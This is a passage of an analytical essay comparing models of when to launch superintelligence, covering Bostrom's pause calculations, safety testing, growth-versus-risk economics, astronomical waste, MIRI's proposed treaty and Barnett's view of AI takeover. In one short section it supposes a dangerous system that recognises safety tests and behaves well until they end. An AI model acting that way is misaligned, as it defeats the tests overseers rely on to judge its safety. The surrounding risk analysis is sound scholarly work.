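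It also shows how much depends on the pause. If people launch as soon as they can, their chance of a good outcome is 50 percent if the system arrives today and 55 percent if it arrives in ten years. A faster timeline is then bad even for people who count only their own lives. Bostrom thinks the arrival date is harder to influence than the length of the pause, and that small changes to the pause probably matter more. But a pause requires a developer or government that can wait, and he notes that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead.

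Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would prefer the later arrival. Ignoring other dangers, humanity has an 84 percent chance of survival if advanced AI arrives in ten years and a 1.3-year pause follows, against 74 percent if it arrives today with the same pause. The person with 40 years left does better with arrival today because they might die during the ten-year wait.

The best pause length in Bostrom's tables mostly reflects his assumptions. It is very often exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes safety progress slows. He gives reasons to expect a burst of progress but no measurements of how large it would be or how long it would last. His more durable conclusion is that any pause should come when researchers can learn the most from it.

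The pause should also be shorter if the world becomes more dangerous in the meantime. Bostrom worries that systems just short of advanced AI could help people make bioweapons or provoke a major war. In the scenario where the system already exists and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the yearly death rate doubled once advanced AI was available.

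### What safety tests add

In the models above, people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom also considers what they should do if they don't know but can run tests. He assumes that when advanced AI becomes available, its probability of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk when tested has a 30 percent chance of failing the test.

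The first such test is quite informative. The seven starting values average 50 percent, which falls to 40 percent after a little over two months of rapid progress, when the test takes place. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Further tests can separate a terrible system from a tolerable one, but Bostrom notes that they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

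When tests are available, people should launch early if the results are good and keep working if they are bad, rather than fix a launch date in advance. In the scenario where the system already exists and later progress is slow, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1 percent and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent. Compared with the best fixed date, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another scenario, testing brings the average launch forward by about two years and slightly raises the risk, but people are still better off.

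Bostrom warns that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on them. His model also assumes that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. If it could, passing would be much weaker evidence of safety.

### Objections and replies

When Bostrom posted the paper online, one reader based an objection on a footnote where Bostrom says that P(doom) could be taken more generally as the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. The reader imagined an offer to kill 97 percent of people so that the remaining 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous. In the now-or-never model, the offer is worth exactly as much as a gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason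 to think the gamble is worse, because it will probably leave nobody to have children. So it seems that anyone who refuses the offer should also refuse the gamble.

Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure marks the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and that he had not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. His later models include some factors the first one ignores. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same. The killing would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians.

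This reply clears up what the 97 percent means but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the best launch date in the later models can still carry a large risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, and only length of life counts, the best launch date is about nine years away, when the risk is still 32 percent. The contrast between killing people and letting a technology go ahead is also weaker than it sounds, since somebody has to decide to launch.

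The same reader tested what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example just given, this modest concern for people not yet born would let them wait nearly 22 years instead of nine, and the risk they should accept at launch would fall from 32 percent to about 16.

A different complaint was that Bostrom neglects medical progress without superintelligence. In his main tables, he assumes that people will keep dying at today's rate until the launch, but he also examines what would happen if that rate fell. He finds that if advanced AI already existed, the risk were 50 percent, and the death rate fell at once to the level that gives a 1,400-year life expectancy, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate of 1.5 percent. The expectation of such medicine might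 be enough to justify a longer wait. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would be less harmful to them than waiting ten years is now.

But he never estimates how likely such medicine is, and a much smaller advance would matter. Halving the death rate lowers the now-or-never threshold only from 97 percent to 94, but in the timing model, with a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, it lengthens the best wait from eight months to more than six years. Bostrom agreed in his replies that better longevity medicine would make a later launch preferable for people alive now. But he said that progress had been slow, and that expensive treatments might not reach much of the world. He also thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, another reason to pause as late as possible. Some readers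 suggested preserving people's brains in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already work, but pointed out that almost nobody uses them.

The angriest criticism was of the moral premise that only people alive now count. If that is true, and only superintelligence can give them vastly longer lives, it is unsurprising that they should accept a large risk to get it. Critics accused Bostrom of burying this assumption. In his conclusion, for example, he calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without repeating in that sentence that he means from the standpoint of existing people.

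Bostrom answered that he had stated the restriction in the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thought it could still be part of a more plausible view, and that it was useful to study the parts separately, as he had done with the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

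Bostrom names the person-affecting view in the second sentence of his abstract and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, so the accusation that he hid the premise goes too far. The surgery comparison is still misleading in two ways. A patient consents to an operation, whereas a few people might launch superintelligence on behalf of everyone. A patient's death also leaves their family and the rest of the world alive, which a failed launch might not.

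Bostrom's premise is also narrower than concern for people alive now. Many of them want their children to have families or humanity to continue, but his models count only the length and quality of their own lives. One critic asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Most would presumably call it a catastrophe, but it would not count as a loss in Bostrom's models.

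Bostrom had planned to analyse the best launch date from the impersonal view as well. In a note at the top of the online version, he explains that he left this out to keep the paper from growing even longer, and that the work "might never get done". He adds that anyone asking which timeline would be best all things considered would have to take other important factors into account.

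## The case for speed from economic growth and protection against other dangers

Bostrom's argument for speed is mostly about how long people live. Self-described accelerationists care about that too, but they put more weight on economic growth. The best known of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, argues in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that growth is the main source of human welfare and that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented. In another essay from the same year, he dismissed fears of extinction as unscientific because nobody had proposed a test that could prove them wrong. Supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, reach similar conclusions from a loose theory, borrowed from physics, that intelligence tends to spread and that people should help it do so.

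Andreessen could be right that AI would increase growth and save lives, but still be wrong about extinction. His objection that nobody can test the claim that catastrophe is likely applies equally to the claim that it is unlikely, so it is no reason to treat the risk as zero. Several economists have asked what follows if growth is very valuable and the danger is real.

### Getting through a dangerous period faster

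Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that developing technology faster can itself make people safer. They object to models in which a society that stops developing technology faces no risk. Once a dangerous technology such as nuclear weapons exists, its risk continues even if development stops, and even a small yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain.

Suppose a society needs 50 years to develop defences against a technology that has a 0.4 percent chance of destroying it in any year. The total risk is about 18 percent. If all technology moves twice as fast, the society needs only 25 years and the risk falls to about 10 percent. At half speed, it rises to 33 percent.

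The result changes if the danger comes from the inventions themselves. Ten inventions that each carry a 2 percent risk combine to a risk of about 18 percent, whether they arrive over ten years or a hundred. If hurrying raises the risk of each one to 3 percent, the total rises to about 26 percent. This is the distinction between state and step hazards described earlier. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version of it in a model of AI research.

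Their other argument is that growth makes people more willing to pay for safety. Aschenbrenner developed it in the original version of the paper, which he wrote alone in 2020. In his version of the "time of perils" view, humanity can already destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend much on protection. As people get richer, another holiday or a bigger car matters less to them, while a longer future matters more. As he explains in an essay extracted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), risk therefore first rises with growth and then falls, in a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the early years more dangerous but brings the safer years forward, so the total risk can fall.

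A formula shows when this works. As Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, restate it, the yearly hazard in the recent version of the model is proportional to

Y^ε × x^β,

where Y is what people could consume if they spent nothing on safety, and x is the share that they actually consume. The exponent ε measures how quickly danger grows with the economy, and β measures how well sacrifice reduces it.

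Suppose the economy quadruples. If ε = 1 and β = 2, the hazard also quadruples when people spend nothing extra on safety. If they consume only a third of their new income, the hazard falls to less than half its old level, and they still consume a third more than before. If instead ε = 2 and β = 1, the same growth without extra safety spending multiplies the hazard by 16. To bring it back to its old level, people would have to consume only a sixteenth of their new income, which is a quarter of what they consumed before the growth. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in 2020 that a catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if danger grows fast enough with the economy and research yields diminishing returns.

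Aschenbrenner was less guarded in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, where he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The newsletter Faster, Please! went further in *AI acceleration*, whose headline called acceleration "the solution to AI risk".

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results don't support that headline. In a 2024 version of their paper, they say that a "sector-neutral" acceleration, one that speeds up all technologies alike, typically lowers long-run risk. This doesn't cover speeding up AI while vaccines, computer security and AI safety research move at their old pace. They also make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration directly adds to the danger. In the December 2025 abstract, they describe a growth rate that minimises risk. They think this rate is typically positive and may easily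 be high. Below it, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, but above it, they have to choose between wealth and safety. A society could therefore be right to reject stagnation and still be developing AI too fast.

The case for speed also depends on how high the peak in risk is. A commenter in the forum thread *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* pointed out that if the present risk is low and a very high peak lies ahead, it might be better not to climb it. At McAleese's figure of 0.003 percent a year for state hazards, about 3,500 years of stagnation would carry the same total risk as a single 10 percent chance of catastrophe from AI. At 0.1 percent a year, roughly the figure once other dangerous inventions are included, it would take only about 105 years. The argument that stagnation is dangerous therefore depends heavily on the risk from those inventions.

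The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the 2020 model's assumption that consumption drives existential risk. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology instead. If so, risk may not fall as the model predicts when a richer society spends more on safety. This criticism seems fair when the model is applied to AI, since a laboratory can build a dangerous system without anyone consuming more.

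### How much risk growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, a planner who wants the best expected outcome for everyone decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone.

The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. American policymakers' figures imply about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. One more year of AI therefore costs 1 percent of something worth six years' consumption, or 6 percent, and brings growth of 10 percent. It is worth having. In general, the planner should keep going as long as

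δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where δ is the yearly risk, v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption, and g is the growth rate. At a risk of 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent, and the planner should never switch the AI on.

As people get richer, v rises, and at a yearly risk of 1 percent the planner stops when v reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones writes as γ and which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If today's consumption is 1 and a year of life gives a utility of 6, then at a curvature of 1 every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 to the utility of a year, however rich people already are. At a curvature of 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Doubling consumption raises it from 6 to 6.5, doubling again raises it to 6.75, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7.

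The planner's choice depends heavily on the curvature. At a curvature of 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer, and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. At 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent. At 3, the planner stops after less than two and a half years.

Like Bostrom, Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble. If the curvature is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, when the average American would refuse to switch the AI on, this person would run it for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10 percent. The same effect makes a richer society spend more on safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where growth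 makes people safer partly because it makes them less willing to take risks for more growth.

### Why longer lives count for more

In his second model, Jones treats extinction as a single risk at the moment of launch, after which the benefits last forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people die at a rate of 1 percent a year. The highest risk the planner should accept is

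1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI),

where U is the total value of everyone's future life, with later years discounted. The table shows Jones's results.

| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only about 7 percent. Infinite wealth can raise the value of a year from 6 to at most 7, so if people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now, the highest acceptable risk is one in seven. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually bring much of the same gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

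Halving the death rate has a much larger effect, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. A person who already has a comfortable house, good food and plenty of free time gets little from another $10,000, but another year lets them enjoy all of those things for longer, and the richer they are, the better that year is. In Jones's phrase, longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both are about years that people do or don't get to live. With his discount rate, halving the death rate raises the discounted years of life by a third, which justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction even if nobody gets any richer.

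On these assumptions, the growth case for AI rests mostly on medical benefits. An AI that made everyone rich but cured no diseases would have to be quite safe to be worth launching, unless the curvature of utility is close to 1. Jones prefers values above 1, partly because at 1 or below the planner would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption.

The medical figures may be too high, though. Jones discounts later years but otherwise gives a person's 150th year the same weight as their 50th. Bostrom found that the acceptable risk is lower if extra years have diminishing value. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and a planner who shared that view would be more cautious.

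### A much more cautious planner

Growiec and Prettner use a similar model but reach a far more cautious conclusion. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year once it takes over the main economic decisions, and they discount the future by 3 percent a year. At a curvature of 1, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent. At 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit falls to 0.28 percent, and at 2 it is about 0.001 percent. They conclude that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk would avoid the technology in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

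They also consider dangers that arise after launch. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner with a curvature of 1.5 would accept the technology only if it gave humanity at least 196 years. If the yearly risk kept rising with consumption, as it might when an AI ignores the side effects of growth, the planner would never accept it. Jones includes only a single risk at launch, so his model covers neither possibility.

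But the figure of 0.28 percent depends more on where Growiec and Prettner set the zero point for the value of life than on realistic risk aversion. They give life no value at subsistence, the lowest consumption that keeps a person alive. Their results imply that they set today's consumption at roughly 47,000 times that level. People that far above subsistence have almost nothing to gain from more wealth. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model.

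If one uses Jones's value of life and keeps all of Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions, the highest acceptable risk at a curvature of 1.5 rises substantially, to about 16 percent. This is within the range of 10 to 25 percent that Growiec and Prettner report for P(doom) estimates by Sam Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, so only a planner who shared the lower estimates would launch. Including longer lives, which Growiec and Prettner's model leaves out, would raise the limit further.

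### Protection against other dangers

Neither model includes the benefit that Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise, that new technology can remove existing dangers. We can add this benefit to Jones's second model by assuming that without AI there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that something else ends humanity, and that AI removes this danger completely. At a curvature of 2, with no change in the ordinary death rate, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 percent to 9.6 percent. Protection against other dangers is therefore worth about as much to this planner as 10 percent annual economic growth.

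Growiec and Prettner agree that protection against other dangers would be a reason to build AI, which could design vaccines or help enforce nuclear disarmament. But they point out that it could also design pathogens or make a nuclear war more likely to escalate, so nobody can say in advance whether it would reduce or increase the other dangers. They also think the risk from AI is several orders of magnitude larger than any background risk it could remove. That is plausible for asteroids and supervolcanoes but less so for engineered pandemics, if Ord's estimate for them is roughly right.

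### Building it at all and building it sooner

Like Bostrom's now-or-never calculation, these limits come from comparing launching AI now with never having it. In Jones's model, a society that turns down AI is stuck with 2 percent growth and today's death rate forever. Comparing launching now with launching later gives very different numbers.

The next table applies Jones's second model to a delay, at a curvature of 2. The first results column gives the highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never. The second gives the break-even risk for launching now instead of next year, if waiting would remove all the risk. The third gives the best length of time to wait if the risk is 20 percent today and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Jones published the 4.9 and 29 percent figures, and the rest are calculations from his inputs.

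| What AI brings | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Break-even risk for one year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 0.19 points | 31 years |
| 10% growth and an end to other dangers of 0.1% a year | 9.6% | 0.29 points | 24 years |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | 0.64 points | 14 years |

In the bottom row, the planner would launch today at a 20 percent risk if the only alternative were never having AI, since that risk is below the limit of 29 percent. If it can wait, the same planner holds off for about 14 years, until the risk has fallen to about 5 percent. Jones's 29 percent limit is therefore not a reason to hurry when waiting is possible, because it applies only to a choice between launching now and never having AI.

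Growth is a particularly weak reason to hurry. A year's delay means people get rich a year later, and at a curvature of 2 the planner would accept a risk of about one in 500 to avoid that. Even at a curvature of 1.01, where the planner would accept a 35 percent risk rather than forgo 10 percent growth forever, avoiding a year's delay justifies only 0.7 percentage points of risk. Including the lower death rate raises this to 1.1 points, close to the 1 percent that Riggs suggested.

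These break-even figures are also upper limits. If next year's launch would carry a 20 percent risk, the 0.64 points would fall to about 0.26.

The difference between never getting AI and getting it later also explains an odd result in Jones. When AI only raises growth, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk, as one would expect. But when Jones lowers the discount rate and also lets AI halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rises. For an AI that brings infinite consumption at once, it goes from 30 percent to 91 percent at a curvature of 2. A patient planner gives great weight to all the future generations who would live longer, and assumes that without AI none of them ever would. If the alternative is getting the same benefits a year later, lowering the discount rate reduces the extra risk worth taking to avoid the delay, from about 0.7 percentage points to 0.5.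 Caring more about the future therefore strengthens the case for building AI eventually but makes getting it soon less important.

The model may still overstate how long people should wait, because it assumes that safety improves by a tenth each year the technology goes unused and that nobody else launches in the meantime. The long waits also depend on the assumption that AI too weak to be dangerous brings none of the benefits. If such AI could raise growth or find cures, people would lose less by waiting.

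### Spending more when there is less time

A planner who can't delay AI can still spend money to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much would be worthwhile, counting only people alive now. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of average income. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of a year's income to limit Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3 percent.

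In Jones's main example, people face a single 1 percent risk of extinction from AI, ten years from now. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's income would remove a quarter of it. He finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of national income on safety every year until the danger arrives. The effectiveness of spending is a guess, so he repeats the calculation ten million times with different assumptions. The best amount averages 8.1 percent a year, but it is zero in a third of cases, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it.

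In the same calculation, a shorter timeline leaves more risk when no one can control the arrival date. If the danger is 20 years away, the best plan is to spend 10.2 percent of income a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.62 percent. If it is five years away, the best plan is to spend 16.9 percent a year, but the total over those five years is less than half as much, and the remaining risk is 0.78 percent. Jones's model doesn't address whether laboratories could put that much money to good use so quickly. If they couldn't, the shorter timeline would leave even more risk.

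## The case for waiting because extinction is permanent

Bostrom's case for an early launch counts only people alive now. In a short 2003 paper on what he called astronomical waste, he worked out what follows if everyone who might ever live counts. People who want to delay AI for the sake of the far future still rely on that argument.

The case for waiting starts from an argument for hurrying. Stars are burning fuel that a more advanced civilisation could use to support life. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars, and supposes that each could support ten billion people. Each century of delay in settling it then loses 10^23 potential lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers powered by those stars could simulate human minds, the loss is about 10^29 lives a second. Someone who wants as many good lives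 as possible would therefore seem to have no better project than speeding up technology.

But extinction would lose all of those lives, while a delay loses only the first few. If the future could last a billion years and each year is worth the same, a one-year delay loses a billionth of its value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds a hundredth of its value, which is ten million times as much. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The break-even risk for getting AI a year earlier is then at most about one in a billion. Even ryan_greenblatt's 0.002 percent, the lowest figure in the forum discussion described earlier, is 20,000 times as high.

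The argument's moral premises are that bringing more happy people into existence is good in itself, and that their welfare counts the same however many other happy people there are and whenever they live. Bostrom says his conclusion would still hold with somewhat weaker premises or some discounting of the future. But an ordinary discount rate greatly shortens the delay worth accepting. At 1 percent a year, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent is worth a delay of about 15 months.

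The figure of ten million years also shows how little is lost by postponing AI. It isn't a recommended wait, because something else could wipe out humanity in the meantime. If other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of doing so each year, they cancel the gain from an 80 to an 81 percent chance of survival in about 12 years. At McAleese's figure of 0.003 percent for state hazards, they take about 400 years. This is why the person in the simple model who worried only about extinction waited 30 years and not millions. That person could leave ordinary deaths out of the calculation because, by Bostrom's argument, they count for very little compared with the whole future.

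In the same paper, Bostrom gives different advice to people with a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will benefit from settling other galaxies, each existing person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom considers preventing that very important, but not so important that it completely outweighs other goals, since the loss is comparable in scale to those from poverty, hunger and disease. He also thought it unreasonable to assume less than about a 1 percent chance that some people alive today will live to benefit. Those people would gain a great deal from humanity's survival, but only if the technology arrives before they die. He concluded that people with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, and he quantified the argument in his 2026 paper.

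### How much waiting has to achieve

A supporter of a pause applied this reasoning to AI in a post on the forum LessWrong. The author gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance of going well if developers build it by 2034, and a 70 percent chance if they wait until 2100. A good outcome is worth $10^26, roughly the yearly output of a trillion Earths. The 66-year delay costs 1 percent of that, mostly in avoidable illness and death. A bad outcome is worth −$10^18, which is too small beside the other figures to matter. The expected values are then

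building by 2034: 0.5 × 10^26 = 5 × 10^25

waiting until 2100: 0.7 × 0.99 × 10^26 ≈ 6.9 × 10^25.

The whole advantage of waiting comes from the assumed 20-point gain. Readers are told to add 20 points or more to whatever chance they give an early launch, because more time would let safety research catch up. Without any gain, building in 2034 would be slightly better. Waiting breaks even at a gain of about half a percentage point, since a 50.5 percent chance of 99 is worth about the same as a 50 percent chance of 100.

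So the author could be wrong about nearly all of the 20 points and still be right to wait, but only because this valuation treats the delay as a very small loss. The next table keeps the 50 percent chance for 2034 and changes the loss assigned to the 66-year delay, using the background hazards from the simple model.

| What the delay costs | Share of the good outcome lost | Smallest gain that justifies waiting |
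|---|---|---|
| The post's own estimate | 1% | 0.5 points |
| Extinction from causes other than AI, 0.1% a year | 6% | 3.4 points |
| Deaths among everyone alive, 0.76% a year | 39% | 33 points |
| One's own death, with 40 years left | 81% | No gain is large enough |

The author doubts that any reasonable choice of numbers would change the conclusion. The last two rows change it, and the people they describe can accept both of the author's probabilities. They might still favour a pause of five or ten years, because the post compares only two dates, 66 years apart.

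Another problem with a threshold as low as half a point is that a delay could make a good outcome less likely, for instance by letting a less careful developer catch up. If it lowered the chance of success by even a fraction of a point, the same valuation would count against waiting. With stakes this large, whether a delay raises the chance of success matters far more than by how much.

### If current methods almost always fail

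Yudkowsky and Soares start from a much higher estimate of the risk. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond soon and aggressively. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he says that developers grow today's AI systems instead of crafting them. They train a system until it behaves well enough, without designing its goals or fully understanding how it works, so its behaviour is hard to predict or control. With most technologies, people learn from failures and try again, but nobody would be left to do that if a superintelligence killed everyone.

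If the choice were now or never, Bostrom's calculation would favour launching even at a 95 percent risk. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, calls "now or never" a false choice. He was once an accelerationist, and he and Soares would think it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. But they think learning to build it safely will take much longer, and that a faster schedule removes the only chance of doing so.

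A small example shows how strong this argument is if the risk really is that high. Suppose a launch with today's methods goes well 5 percent of the time, and a pause has a one in ten chance of producing a method that works 90 percent of the time. The chance of a successful launch after the pause is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5 percent.

That is worth a wait of almost 40 years even to the person with 40 years left, who had the most reason to hurry in the earlier examples. If the risk today were 10 percent, the same person should wait no more than about four years, even if the pause removed all of it. People who share MIRI's estimate can therefore agree on a long delay even if they disagree about how much future generations matter. But the estimate is a judgment, and it is far above the 5 to 18 percent in the surveys McAleese cites. Without it, the case for such a long wait is much weaker.

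Waiting can have some value even if nobody finds a better method. A commenter called random developer expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence eventually, even with a pause, but would still rather everyone died ten years later, because that would add 80 billion years of human life. For people alive now, this is a good reason to wait only if the risk of disaster is above about 97 percent, the same threshold as in Bostrom's now-or-never calculation.

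Yudkowsky also disputes how much the sick and old would lose by waiting. He argues that researchers can develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines without superintelligence, with help from narrow AI systems. He also recommends brain preservation for people who die in the meantime. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the related claim that AI tools short of general intelligence could provide almost everything people want from AI. If they are right, the background risk of death falls and a longer wait becomes best, as Bostrom found when he assumed slower ageing. But neither gives a date for these cures, which might come too late for a patient with two years to live.

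### A ban on superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the kind of agreement they want in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would prohibit training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, far fewer than companies now use for their leading models, or further training an existing model with more than 10^23. Developers would have to report training runs above 10^22 operations in advance. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. A new international agency could grant exceptions, such as for medical technology.

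These limits would stop developers well before superintelligence. According to the draft, this margin is needed because nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares call their thresholds best guesses that need more study.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a similar halt. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will does not yet exist. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Whether governments see a ban as in their interest depends on what they believe about the risk. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky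 and Soares accept that a state might be reckless enough to build superintelligence if it expected a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are so bad that a government that understood them would want to join a ban.

According to the same page, a delay of eighty years, about as long as the world has lived with nuclear weapons, might well be enough. At the constant hazard used above, the person with 40 years left has about a 14 percent chance of living that long. That is better than a 5 percent chance today, but only if the eighty years make success almost certain.

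### Slowing down as a neglected option

For years, many people who feared extinction from AI did little to try to slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) describes people around her who would spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but dismiss the idea of coordinating enough people to stop a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. She thought both were difficult and that it was far from obvious which was harder. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, but thought the first guess should be "probably", and that people should think hard before rejecting the idea.

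Grace uses "slowing down" to mean much more than a worldwide halt. It includes funders moving money from risky projects to safer ones, laboratories agreeing in advance when to pause, and scientists refusing certain work. She suspects that people treat any temporary delay as worthless, but in the simple model a few years can matter a great deal.

She also rejects the idea that a valuable technology is bound to arrive as fast as possible. Countries have held back human cloning without an explicit agreement between them, even though cloning might make them more competitive. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium that killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Technologies can also be delayed when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to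 turn it into a drug until 1939.

These examples show that people can slow valuable technologies, but some are also evidence that doing so causes harm. If the strep ban delayed a working vaccine by even a few years, more than a million people may have died as a result. Cloning is also easier to give up than AI, because a country that does so loses little in the next few years. And slowing AI is a less neglected option than it was in 2022. By September 2026, Amodei was publicly arguing for a slower pace while running one of the leading developers.

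### Whether a future run by AI would be worthless

Bostrom's 2003 argument assumes that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of the future's value. Matthew Barnett, who supports faster AI development, disputes this assumption in the case of AI. He co-founded an AI start-up, so he has an interest in the answer, but his argument is serious.

Barnett compares a takeover by AI with an asteroid strike that destroys all complex life. The asteroid would leave nothing behind, but AI systems that killed or overpowered humanity might build their own civilisation and spread across the galaxy. Utilitarians care about welfare regardless of species, and several popular theories of consciousness imply that AI could be conscious. If it is, the future would belong to different beings instead of being lost. Barnett likens this to each human generation dying and being replaced by the next.

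He then argues that nobody has good evidence about whether an AI civilisation would contain more or less value than a human one. If the long-run effects could be good or bad, he thinks people should suspend judgment about them and focus on what they can assess, mostly the effect on people alive now. He assumes for illustration that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. About 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of the world's population, would die during those ten years. If AI could have saved them, that is a lot of deaths to accept to lower the risk by one percentage point.

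Barnett calls human extinction a disaster for everyone alive when it happens, and accepts that a utilitarian could consistently support delay if AI were likely to lack consciousness or to cause great suffering. He objects that most advocates of delay never make that case and rely instead on a preference for the human species. In an earlier analysis, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considered three moral perspectives and found a significant delay clearly beneficial from only one, a view he does not find compelling.

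Barnett's argument depends on how much value misaligned AI would create. Suppose the future it created would be worth a fraction v of a good future in which AI shares human aims. With the LessWrong post's numbers, building in 2034 is worth 0.5 + 0.5v and waiting is worth 0.99 × (0.7 + 0.3v), so building early is better only if v is above about 95 percent. If waiting raised the chance of success by one percentage point instead of 20, v would only have to be above about a third. But if a delay loses as little value as Bostrom calculated in 2003, v would have to be almost exactly 1. Barnett therefore needs his claim that, as far as anyone can tell, the two futures are about equally good.

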